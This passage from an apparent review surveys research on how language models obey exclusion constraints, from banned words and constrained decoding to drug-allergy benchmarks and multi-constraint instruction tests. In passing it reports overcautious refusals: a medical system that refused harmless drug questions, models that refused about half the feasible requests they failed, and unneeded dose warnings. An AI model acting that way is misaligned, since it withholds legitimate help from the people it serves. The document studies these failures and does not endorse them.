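An instruction changes the probabilities of tokens only indirectly. Constrained decoding instead sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero before the software picks the next token. Candussio and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

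In the simpler version, the software compiles a list of forbidden tokens before the model starts to write. Tokens are often fragments of words, so the researchers blocked every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, as well as longer tokens that began with the stem. This blocks too many tokens. When one card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, the software blocked 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated to the phrase, because *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") are among the most common words in Italian.

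The other version uses backtracking. The model writes freely, and each time it completes a word, the software compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If the stem matches one of them, the software returns to the start of the word, blocks the word's first token at that position only, and lets the model continue.

| Model | Complied with the ban in the prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Backtracking |
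|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Gemma used no forbidden words under either version. It still failed on 1.5% and 3.6% of cards because its descriptions gave away the target word, which the software did not block. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target on 3.1% of cards when the ban was in the prompt and on 17.5% under both kinds of blocking. When software blocks the most likely words, their probability shifts to the remaining ones, and the next candidate may be just as unacceptable.

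Blocking words in software also caused about 6% of the descriptions in the human guessing test to switch out of Italian, which did not happen when the ban was only in the prompt. But blocking did not make the text less useful overall, since people guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under blocking and 23% of those written under a ban in the prompt.

The researchers also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts inside Gemma by steering its internal state away from them, without listing any forbidden words in the prompt. This method came closest to banning a meaning, and it worked worst. Compliance was 55.7%, compared with 34.0% without any restriction, and 45% of the descriptions in the guessing test switched to another language.

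Backtracking can handle long lists. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used it to remove up to 8,000 overused words and phrases from stories written by Gemma 3 12B. At its strictest setting, it eliminated all of them with no loss in writing quality, as graded by another model. Blocking tokens outright with 8,000 entries lowered the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100, because a ban on "catatonic" can also rule out every other word that starts with the token "cat". Backtracking reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000, although a more efficient implementation could lessen the slowdown.

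How much a block harms the output depends on whether good alternatives exist. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's preferred token at the start of every word, which is much more than any realistic ban would block. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in Rana's study, still solved 48% of the school maths problems that it had solved without interference. On programming tasks, nearly every model's score fell to zero, because a programming keyword such as "return" lacks the synonyms that ordinary language offers. A menu is more like ordinary language, since a cook can replace almost any single food.

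### Rules against coding habits

Programming is a more practical test of habit than word games, because developers often tell a model which tools to use or avoid, and a program can check whether the code complies. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave several models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Before the test, Tang labelled two of the six rules as likely to go against the models' usual way of writing code.

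The models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the rules against their habits, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. Of the 47 violations, 46 involved rules against habit. Two rules about how to style a web page accounted for 36 of the violations, and the models broke them in 81% and 90% of attempts. They rarely or never broke most of the other rules against habit. In five cases two of the rules conflicted, so the model could not have followed both. The 9.3-point gap is therefore an average over a few strong habits and many weak ones, and it is a poor guide to how often a model will break a particular rule.

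Tang's follow-up experiment, which tested eight new rules on one model (Opus), is closer to the problem of allergens. The model broke only one rule, but it broke that one every time. The rule banned urllib, a Python library for working with web addresses. The model didn't use urllib to fetch web pages, which was the program's main job, but it did use one part of the library, urllib.parse, for the minor task of splitting up an address. This resembles a plan that leaves out bowls of nuts but includes a sauce made with them. Tang points out that a ban on a whole library may be harder to follow than a ban on one specific tool.

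Training can also create new habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins in their metaphors. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit had then spread to answers without that personality. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool. To deal with the cause, it also removed the reward and filtered the training data. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked, but the episode shows that a model's tendency to use a word can change from one version to the next.

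Rewording a rule helped in some tests and not in others. Tang wrote the same rules as full sentences, short phrases and compact tags, and compliance stayed within one percentage point. Changing a prohibition into a positive instruction may matter more. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested 11 models on different wordings of the same requirement, an answer with an exact number of words. The models complied 49.5% of the time when the rule said what to do and 39.0% when it used a negative. Several wordings built on "avoid" or "no length other than" did worse still. A rule like "no tree nuts" is harder to make positive, because the user would have to list every food that is allowed.

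### From words to allergens

Rana's percentages don't apply to meal plans. They come from one small model, and the Taboo results show how much compliance depends on the model and on whether it reasons first. Rana's prompts also ask for a single word and forbid the best one. If each item in a 35-item plan had the 5.4% violation rate of the low-pressure prompts, 86% of plans would contain the forbidden food. Even the January 2023 version of ChatGPT did far better than that with every allergen except nuts.

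The link between pressure and violations is more likely to carry over, because it appears in Rana's data and, less directly, in Tang's, with different models and very different tasks. In a diet, violations would then concentrate where the excluded food is the usual choice, such as nuts in granola or milk in porridge. A tester could check this without access to the model's internal state by requesting many menus with no exclusion, counting how often each food appears, and then repeating the requests with the exclusion added.

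An allergen is also a category, whereas all of these tests except Tang's urllib rule relied mainly on lists of specific words. Tree nuts include almonds, cashews, hazelnuts and walnuts, and are also found in marzipan, praline and many kinds of granola. The pressure towards the category is the sum of the pressures towards each food. If a model planning a breakfast gives almond milk a probability of 4%, granola with nuts 4% and hazelnut spread 2%, the chance of a nut is 10%, even though each food is unlikely on its own.

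Models can follow the named part of a ban better than the rest. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words. The companion used the listed words 16 to 19 times less often per message than in texts it wrote without that instruction, but unlisted sensory words remained about twice as common as in its users' messages. This result comes from one model, and "poetic" has much vaguer limits than "tree nut", but it suggests that naming almonds and cashews in a request would protect better against those two than against pine nuts or praline.

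Naming forbidden items could also prime the model to mention them. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead ("do not mention any cities") so that the forbidden word never enters the prompt, but did not test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested bans that described a concept without naming it. These worked as well as direct bans and produced the same slight drift towards the subject. For a severe allergy, it is probably safer to name both the category and its common members, because priming accounted for a minority of failures even in Rana's small model, and a model given only "tree nuts" has to infer that the rule covers marzipan.

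Constrained decoding doesn't solve the problem either, because it blocks words, and a food can contain an allergen that its name doesn't mention. Software that blocks "cashew" would stop the model from writing "pesto with cashews", but the model could still write "pesto", and the reader would lose the only warning. It would also block the safe instruction "choose a pesto without cashews". To block the food itself, the software would need to look up which products contain it.

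## Drugs prescribed against a recorded allergy

A drug's name doesn't always show that it contains an allergen. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but searching the prescription for the word "penicillin" won't find it. Hospital prescribing is a useful test case because the patient's record lists known allergies. Researchers can confirm that the model had the exclusion in its context and look up which drugs it rules out in reference works.

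### Contraindications and cross-reactivity

A contraindication is a condition that makes a drug's risk of harm outweigh any benefit. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic that doctors must not give to people with myasthenia gravis because it can worsen the muscle weakness the disease causes. An allergy to a drug is also a contraindication, and it acts as an exclusion constraint for a model that writes prescriptions.

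Someone allergic to one drug may also react to a similar one, which is called cross-reactivity. Penicillins are the most common cause of drug allergy and affect about 10% of patients, according to the review *Drug allergy*. Carbapenems, a related group of antibiotics, rarely cause a reaction in people allergic to penicillins. *Agent, Dose and Duration* puts cross-reactivity with older cephalosporins, another related group, at about 4.3%. A recorded penicillin allergy therefore rules out amoxicillin but usually not a carbapenem, and the doctor decides whether to use some cephalosporins.

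Allergy records are often wrong. The same review estimates that 80–90% of people who report a penicillin allergy are not truly allergic. A model can't identify these patients from the word "penicillins" alone, so it has to treat the entry as binding unless the record contains a test result ruling out the allergy.

### How RxEval makes a penicillin tempting

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions drawn from the records of 584 hospital patients in the United States. Each question asks which drugs to prescribe at one moment in a hospital stay. The prompt starts with the patient's profile, which includes allergies, medical history and drugs taken at home. A timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions follows, and the answer options come last. The median prompt has 3,111 tokens and the longest has more than 118,000,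 so a lot of text can separate the allergy from the drug it rules out.

The correct options are the drugs the hospital prescribed at that moment, each with its dose and route. To produce the five wrong options, a language model first wrote out the reasoning behind each correct drug. In one example, a scan shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. An allergy rules out penicillins and related drugs, the dose must be adjusted for failing kidneys, and the doctor chooses levofloxacin.

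The model then ignored or altered one step and prescribed again. Without the allergy, the natural choice is amoxicillin-clavulanate, a standard treatment for this kind of pneumonia, so it becomes a wrong option that looks right to anyone who overlooks the allergy. A further check removed options that were wrong for everybody, such as nitrofurantoin, which doesn't treat pneumonia.

A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable. The physician did not review the options marked correct, so the answer key is right only if the hospital prescribed well.

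### Few fully correct prescriptions

Chen and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, precision, recall and F1. Exact match, a form of strict satisfaction, is the share of questions on which the model chose all the right drugs and no others. Precision is the share of the chosen drugs that were right, and recall is the share of the right drugs that the model chose. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

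| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 67.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1% | 67.1% | 85.8% | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 58.9 |

GPT-5 has the highest exact-match score, at 48.7%. The paper's abstract gives 46.1%, the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads on F1. Neither figure measures how often answers are safe, because exact match counts an answer as wrong whether it leaves out a useful drug or includes a dangerous one.

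GPT-5's exact match fell from 69.2% on questions with one correct drug to 6.0% on those with seven or more. Some decline is inevitable because the model has more decisions to get right. On a question with six options, one of them correct, an exact match of 69.2% corresponds to about 94% accuracy on each option. The same accuracy over 12 options would give an exact match of 48%, far above 6%. GPT-5's low recall suggests it often stopped before choosing every drug the patient needed. Gemini 3 Flash chose drugs more freely, and its exact match fell less, from 36.7% to 20.0%.

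The decline over a hospital stay was smaller and varied more between models. Questions from the last third of a stay contained about 31 clinical events on average, compared with about 8 in the first third. Gemini 3 Flash lost 6.8 points of F1 between the first and last thirds and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 5.7, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.7 and GPT-5 gained half a point. Longer records may have caused some of the losses, but patients late in a stay also have different medical problems, and the researchers did not test the same case with a shorter and a longer record.

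A lack of general medical knowledge doesn't explain the low scores well. All eight proprietary models in the test score above 89% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Three models with extra medical training beat their general-purpose counterparts by at most 2.2 F1 points.

### Repeating the allergy list

To find out why models chose drugs that the record ruled out, Chen and colleagues collected the questions on which two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had picked a drug from the patient's allergy list. They reran each question, changing only the prompt, by copying the allergy list word for word to the end, just before the space for the answer. They counted a case as fixed if the model no longer chose any drug to which the patient was allergic.

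| Model | Cases with a drug on the allergy list | Fixed by repeating the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 59 (84.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 58 (86.6%) |
| Total | 137 | 117 (85.4%) |

The original errors affected 4.5% and 4.3% of all 1,547 questions. The rate must be higher among questions where such an error was possible, since many patients have no relevant allergy. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions offered a forbidden drug.

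The repeated list contained no new information, and a second mention of "penicillins" would not teach a model that amoxicillin is one. So if the reminder caused the correction, the original mistake was an oversight error.

Models can usually find facts in a medical record when asked. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* cites evaluations in which they identified clinical findings in notes with at least 90% accuracy. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a model reviewed the medicines of 277 British patients. Most of its failures came from poor reasoning about the patient's circumstances, and few came from missing drug knowledge.

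Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when the contraindication is obscure. Rayeed and colleagues searched Wikipedia and research abstracts for facts about 574 drugs. They found 29% of the diseases that the drugs treat but only 16% of the conditions that rule them out. Small open models were also weaker on contraindications. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on what a drug treats but by only 5.0 on who must not take it. But when given a passage stating the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a passage about a drug's benefits. The study covered diseases, not allergies, and the link between amoxicillin and penicillin is far better known than most of the facts it tested.

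### What the rerun could not show

Chen and colleagues reran only the questions the model had gotten wrong, so the number of errors could only fall or stay the same. Suppose that 467 questions offered a drug on the patient's allergy list, and that a model chose that drug 15% of the time, on different questions whenever the prompt changed. The first run would produce 70 errors. If those 70 questions were rerun, the model would get about 60 of them right even if the reminder had no effect, which is almost exactly Gemini 3 Flash's result. Rerunning the other 397 would produce about 60 new errors, but the study didn't rerun them.

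In this extreme example, the model was set to pick its most probable answer each time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 85% fix rate. But any added text can change a close decision, and the experiment had no control to show how often that happened. The researchers could have repeated an irrelevant part of the profile, such as the family history, and counted the fixes.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran a similar control on other tasks. They repeated the whole prompt for seven models answering without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated words, not the extra length.

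Their explanation is that a model processes text in order, so it processes the early part of a prompt without access to what comes later. In RxEval, the allergy list comes before the drug options. Repeating the list after the options lets the model process each allergy with the candidate drugs already in its context. If this is what fixed the 117 cases, the errors were still oversights, but repeating the entire prompt might have worked just as well. Placing the allergies after the options from the start might have prevented many of the errors. Repetition may also help less when a model reasons before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found significant gains in only 5 of 28 combinations and a loss in one.

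The experiment also couldn't detect excessive caution. A model that rejected every antibiotic after the reminder would count as corrected, even if the patient had pneumonia and one of the options was safe. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 117 corrected answers were right in every other respect. They also didn't repeat the list in questions the model had answered correctly, where the repetition might have made it reject a suitable cephalosporin.

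Models are worse at withdrawing a drug warning than at giving one, so excessive caution is a real risk. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, gave 28 models pairs of nearly identical cases in which one detail decided whether a safety rule applied. Average accuracy was 57.7% when the detail triggered the rule and 37.1% when it switched the rule off. In one case, the rule called for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if kidney function was below 30 millilitres per minute, and the patient's was 52. A medical model noted this figure and identified the right answer, but then recommended the lower dose anyway. The strongest model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly higher on withdrawing warnings than on giving them.

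A broad safety instruction can worsen answers in cases it wasn't written for. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that must check each drug against the patient's condition. The developers first applied the check only to writing tasks, such as translating a leaflet for a patient. When they extended it to all tasks, the overall score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because the system refused harmless educational questions that mentioned drugs.

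Of the 137 errors, 20 remained after the reminder. In some, the model may not have identified the drug as a member of the forbidden group. In others, it may have selected the drug as the best choice despite taking the allergy into account, or missed the allergy list both times. Testing the models on each drug and allergy separately, as Simhi and colleagues did with trivia questions, would show which errors came from missing knowledge.

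### Enoxaparin and the heparin allergy

Chen and colleagues illustrate oversight with a case in which GPT-5.4 prescribed enoxaparin to a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Both drugs prevent blood clots. Avoiding this error requires reading the patient's record and knowing that enoxaparin is a low-molecular-weight heparin, although the researchers write that such errors "require no reasoning to avoid". Manufacturers make enoxaparin by breaking ordinary heparin into smaller molecules, as *Delayed-type heparin allergy* explains.

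Sanofi lists known hypersensitivity to heparin as a contraindication for its brand of enoxaparin, but patients allergic to one heparin don't always react to another. *Localized and Generalized Skin Adverse Drug Reactions to Nadroparin Calcium Injection* cites reports that 33–73% of people allergic to one low-molecular-weight heparin also react to another. One pregnant woman in that study developed a rash from nadroparin but tolerated enoxaparin. A specialist might try a different heparin after careful assessment, but a model with only the word "heparin" in the allergy field has no grounds for doing so.

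To avoid the error, GPT-5.4 had to detect the allergy in the record, identify enoxaparin as a heparin, and connect the two when choosing a drug. It can very probably identify enoxaparin as a heparin, since the link appears in the drug's official prescribing information. Habit may have interfered with making the connection, as it did with forbidden words in Rana's tests. Hospitals give drugs of this kind so routinely that Chen and colleagues list preventive heparin among the standing orders that don't reflect a decision about the individual patient. Enoxaparin is also one of the correct answers in the sample question they wrote to show the format.

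The repetition experiment can't settle the cause of GPT-5.4's errors, because it tested only the two Flash models. Their F1 scores also fell more than those of the other 14 models as hospital stays went on, so they may be unusually prone to losing track of early information. A reminder might fix a smaller share of GPT-5.4's errors, since more of them could come from difficulty with the pharmacology.

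### Stated and implied risks

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 2,443 simulated doctor-patient consultations. In 1,063 of them, something about the patient ruled out a drug. In the other 1,380, a drug would interact dangerously with a medicine the patient was already taking. Each question offered a safe and effective drug, an effective drug that was unsafe for this patient, and a drug unrelated to the symptoms.

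| | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (DeepSeek-R1) | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Average of eight models | 44.2% | 28.2% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On interactions, every model except DeepSeek-R1 scored below the roughly one third expected from guessing, so something must have drawn those models towards wrong options. It was most likely the unsafe drug, which matches the symptoms and is wrong only because of the patient's other medicine. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were unsafe drugs and how many were unrelated ones.

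The paper concludes that models do worse when a consultation implies a risk without stating it. This is plausible, because a model has to infer an implied risk before it can take it into account. However, the paper doesn't score stated and implied risks separately, and it supports the conclusion mainly with the gap between contraindications and interactions. That gap could have other causes. For example, a patient may state plainly that they take a certain medicine, but the model may not know that it interacts with the new drug.

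The answer key is also weaker than RxEval's. The researchers counted a drug as safe if their database did not list the danger in the consultation, so a gap in the database could make an unsafe drug the "correct" answer. GPT-4 scored the cases for realism and accuracy, and the paper reports no review by doctors or pharmacists. Faulty questions could explain some of the below-chance scores. The models tested, which include GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, are also old.

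### Why these are not everyday error rates

In both tests, the researchers placed a tempting wrong drug among the options. This helps find weaknesses, but it makes the dangerous situation far more common than it is in practice. For example, if 10% of patients have a recorded penicillin allergy, a penicillin would otherwise be the first choice for one in five of them, and a model prescribes one anyway in 10% of those cases, the model would make this mistake for 0.2% of all patients, or one in 500.

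Some tests deliberately select scenarios that models are likely to fail. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes from simulated consultations and wrote a new scenario to provoke each one again. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both handled a scenario correctly, a language model could rewrite it to be harder. At least one of the two models repeated the mistake in 524 of 791 contraindication scenarios, or 66%. The 66% measures how well the scenarios reproduce known mistakes, not how often these models ignore contraindications in general.

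Multiple-choice tests can also make prescribing look easier than it is, because the right drugs are always on the list. A model that writes its own prescription has to generate them, and it may prescribe a safe drug that the test did not offer or a dangerous one that nobody thought to include.

Studies of real use give lower figures. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators judged 7.8% of responses from an AI system in African primary care clinics potentially harmful and 2.5% a major safety concern. These figures cover all kinds of harmful advice, and the study does not count allergy violations separately. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in another 42.

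An average over all patients can still understate the danger to the few at risk. In the example above, the model's overall error rate is one in 500, but a patient with a penicillin allergy and an infection that doctors usually treat with penicillin faces a one-in-ten risk. RxEval's questions are closer to that patient's situation than a clinic-wide average is. A hospital choosing a model would need both figures.

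## Many constraints in one request

People who need one exclusion often need several. Someone with a penicillin allergy may also avoid milk, take a statin that interacts with grapefruit, and want to lose weight. Each added rule gives the model another way to get the plan wrong, so a model that follows one rule reliably may still fail when a request contains five.

### From three constraints to dozens

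*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with one to three instructions each. A program can check every instruction, such as a minimum number of words. An answer succeeds only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. GPT-4 succeeded on 76.9% of prompts and followed 83.6% of instructions counted individually. Forbidden words are one of the 25 instruction types, but the results combine them with required keywords and letter counts.

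*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added constraints to requests one at a time, up to five. GPT-4 met every constraint in 84.7% of requests with one constraint and 61.9% of those with five, but GPT-4 itself judged the answers that a program could not check. Some requests forbade certain keywords, but exclusions have no separate score. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went beyond ten constraints and also required the model to meet all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 22.0% of the easiest requests and 13.5% of the hardest. This test also groups required and excluded keywords in one class.

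On the hardest RECAST requests, Gemini met all the program-checked constraints in 20.0% of cases and all the GPT-4o-judged constraints in 68.5%. The judged constraints, such as a polite tone, may be easier to meet, but GPT-4o may also be a lenient judge. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) graded a single set of answers both ways in *When Instructions Multiply*. With ten instructions per request, GPT-4o accepted 65.7% of the answers as fully correct, while a program accepted 21.3%.

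*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several later tests. One, AdvancedIF, has up to 20 criteria per dialogue and passes an answer only if an LLM judge finds that it meets all of them. GPT-5 scored 77.9%. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports both the share of tasks that pass every check and the average share of checks passed.

### Two ways to score the same answers

Suppose a test has *m* requests with *k* constraints each. Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the answer to request *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 if it does not. The two scores are then

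strict satisfaction = (1/*m*) × sum over all requests *i* of [*s*(*i*, 1) × *s*(*i*, 2) × … × *s*(*i*, *k*)]

average satisfaction = (1/(*m* × *k*)) × sum over all requests *i* of [*s*(*i*, 1) + *s*(*i*, 2) + … + *s*(*i*, *k*)]

Strict satisfaction multiplies an answer's 0-or-1 constraint scores, so one missed constraint makes the result zero, while average satisfaction takes their mean and falls only slightly when there are many constraints. If every answer misses exactly one of eight constraints, average satisfaction is 87.5% and strict satisfaction is 0%.

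### One to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva measured both scores as the number of constraints grew. Each request asked for a short text on a topic and listed 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight characters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software rejected contradictory combinations and shuffled the order of the constraints. Fifteen models answered, and deterministic checks produced 369,753 verdicts.

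Average satisfaction fell gradually and closely followed the curve

average satisfaction = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint thus cut the average to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to requests with one to eight constraints. It predicted the results for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. At *k* = 8, the curve gives an average of 41%, but the models met all eight constraints in 5.7% of requests. They met all eleven in fewer than 2%.

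These are the five models with the highest strict scores over the whole test:

| Model | Strict satisfaction | Average satisfaction | Constraints at which strict satisfaction falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 55.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 56.6% | 3 |

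Long requests have more weight in the average column, which counts each constraint once, than in the strict column, which counts each request once. This difference makes the gap between the columns look smaller than it is. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% strict satisfaction at three constraints or fewer.

The ranking partly reflects the test's format. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the other models could write only 4,096. Claude ranked tenth when it was held to the lower limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program graded the whole response, including any reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

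Vasileva concludes that performance is reliable only up to five or six constraints, but any such limit depends on what counts as success. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, rules for replacing words in a meaningless text, and found that it could handle 37 or 38 rules if up to 5% of the replacements could be wrong. In a study that Kutomanov summarises, Eliav accepted no errors, and almost none of the answers from five models met that standard with 80 rules.

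### Do the constraints fail independently?

The pooled results don't fit Vasileva's description of the failures as nearly independent. If they were, strict satisfaction would be roughly the product of the individual pass rates. Raising the 41% average to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, but the models achieved 5.7%, roughly 70 times as much.

Pooling different models explains part of the gap. For example, if one model meets each constraint 76% of the time and another 6%, their average is 41%. If each model's failures are independent, the better model meets all eight constraints in 0.76^8 = 11.1% of requests and the other almost never does. Their pooled strict satisfaction is then 5.6%.

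Differences between constraints can have the same effect, but only if the easy ones occur together. Suppose a single model meets easy rules 76% of the time and hard ones 6%. If half its requests contain eight easy rules and the other half eight hard ones, its strict satisfaction is again 5.6%. If every request contains four of each, its strict satisfaction is practically zero. Vasileva drew the rules at random, which mixes easy and hard ones, although rejecting contradictory combinations may have left some clusters.

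The 15 real models differ less than the two in the example. Raising each model's average at eight constraints to the eighth power and taking the mean of the results gives a strict rate of about 1.5%. Differences between models explain much of the gap, but the observed rate is still almost four times higher.

The leading models also had higher strict rates than independent failures would predict. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in requests with six, which predicts a strict rate of 40%, but its actual rate was at least 50%. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% in requests with five, which predicts 33%, but its actual rate was also at least 50%. Both models' failures were concentrated in fewer requests than they would be if failures were independent.

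A model can fail many of a request's rules at once by refusing to write the text. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible requests they failed.

Vasileva compares strict satisfaction with the rate predicted if constraints were independent, but the result is hard to interpret. Strict satisfaction exceeded the prediction by 26 percentage points with one constraint and by about one point with eleven. With one constraint, strict and average satisfaction are the same, so a link between constraints cannot explain the 26 points. Vasileva apparently based the prediction on pass rates pooled across requests with different numbers of constraints, and these rates are too low for requests with few constraints.

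Vasileva's evidence that constraints fail almost independently is the correlation φ between pairs of constraints, which is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The mean φ over 601 pairs was 0.067. This is small for one pair, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of equally correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of meeting all eight constraints from 0.08% under independence to 0.5%. For each pair, Vasileva used the median φ across models, which can hide behaviour that only a few models show, such as frequent refusals.

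The weak correlations do show that specific pairs of rules rarely conflict. A conflict would produce a negative φ, and only one pair had a value below −0.05. Users therefore can't fix a long list of rules like these by finding the two that conflict. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

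However, the constraints do affect one another in a general way, since each one failed more often in a longer list. Average satisfaction fell from 71% with one constraint to 41% with eight, even though the individual constraints in longer requests were no harder.

### Forbidden words hold up better than structure

Not all constraints suffered equally from a longer list:

| Constraint | Met when it is the only one | Met on average across requests with 1 to 12 |
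|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid all digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |

Relative to their initial levels, pass rates for structural and ordering rules as a group fell twice as fast as those for rules about particular words and letters. Even with eight or more constraints, models avoided the forbidden word 87% of the time. In another study that Kutomanov summarises, Mittal gave models a second task alongside the formatting rules. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%.

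This is encouraging for exclusions, but the rate for forbidden words may be high partly because the models were unlikely to use many of those words anyway. In Rana's tests, violations were rare for such words. A rate of 87% would also be far too low for excluding an allergen.

A forbidden letter is more like an allergen in one respect, because it can appear in many words, just as milk can appear in many foods. Models avoided it less than half the time, even with no other rule to follow. But language models process tokens rather than individual letters, so this task is hard for a reason that doesn't apply to food.

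The 5,267 failures on forbidden letters include 989 refusals, which counted as failures because the model used the letter while explaining why it could not comply. Refusals made up 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures and 397 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 431, so those models broke the rule in an actual attempt much less often than their scores suggest. In another 210 cases, a model broke the rule by restating it. A person with an allergy is safe if the chatbot declines to write a diet, so a safety test should count refusals separately from violations.

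Of the 4,022 genuine violations, 70.6% occurred in the first fifth of the response, so the growing length of the text was not the main cause. These texts were short, however, and the finding may not hold for long plans.

Vasileva also wrote requests that no answer could satisfy, though only a few of each kind. When a required word contained the forbidden letter, models included the word in 73–100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. A diet request can contain a similar conflict, for example if the user asks for traditional pesto but rules out nuts and milk. The model should point out the conflict, because a plan that includes the named dish and ignores the exclusion is dangerous.

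### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested three remedies on three models each. Telling a model to plan before writing did not help. GPT-5.5 fell below 50% strict satisfaction at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one, and the other models showed no consistent gain. Raising the limit on output length helped more, moving DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five without any planning.

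Asking each model to check and revise its own answer raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven constraints to eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro's strict satisfaction by 11.5 percentage points. It did not improve Claude 4.7 Opus's results.

For the last remedy, each model wrote five answers, and the request counted as a success if any of them met every constraint. This raised Claude 4.6 Opus's threshold from three constraints to five. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would succeed on 67% of requests when given five. The models' largest gains would then have been 51 to 54 percentage points, but they were only 22 to 24. Although the five texts nearly always differed, a model that failed a request once tended to fail it again.

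Retries also require a way to recognise the correct answer. Vasileva had a program that checked every rule, so one good answer in five was enough. Someone with five meal plans and no reliable check of the ingredients doesn't know which one to use.

Giving the rules in stages may be more useful. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a programming test, models followed instructions better when they edited their code over several turns than when they received them all at once.

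### Three allergies, a drug interaction and a calorie target

For example, a person might be allergic to tree nuts, milk and soya, need to avoid grapefruit because of a statin, and want a meal plan with 1,800 kcal a day. This request has four exclusions and one numerical target. The table compares two imaginary models and assumes, for simplicity, that failures are independent. An exclusion counts as met only if the food appears nowhere in the plan.

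| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four exclusions met | 98% of plans | 90% of plans |
| Calorie target met | 50% | 95% |
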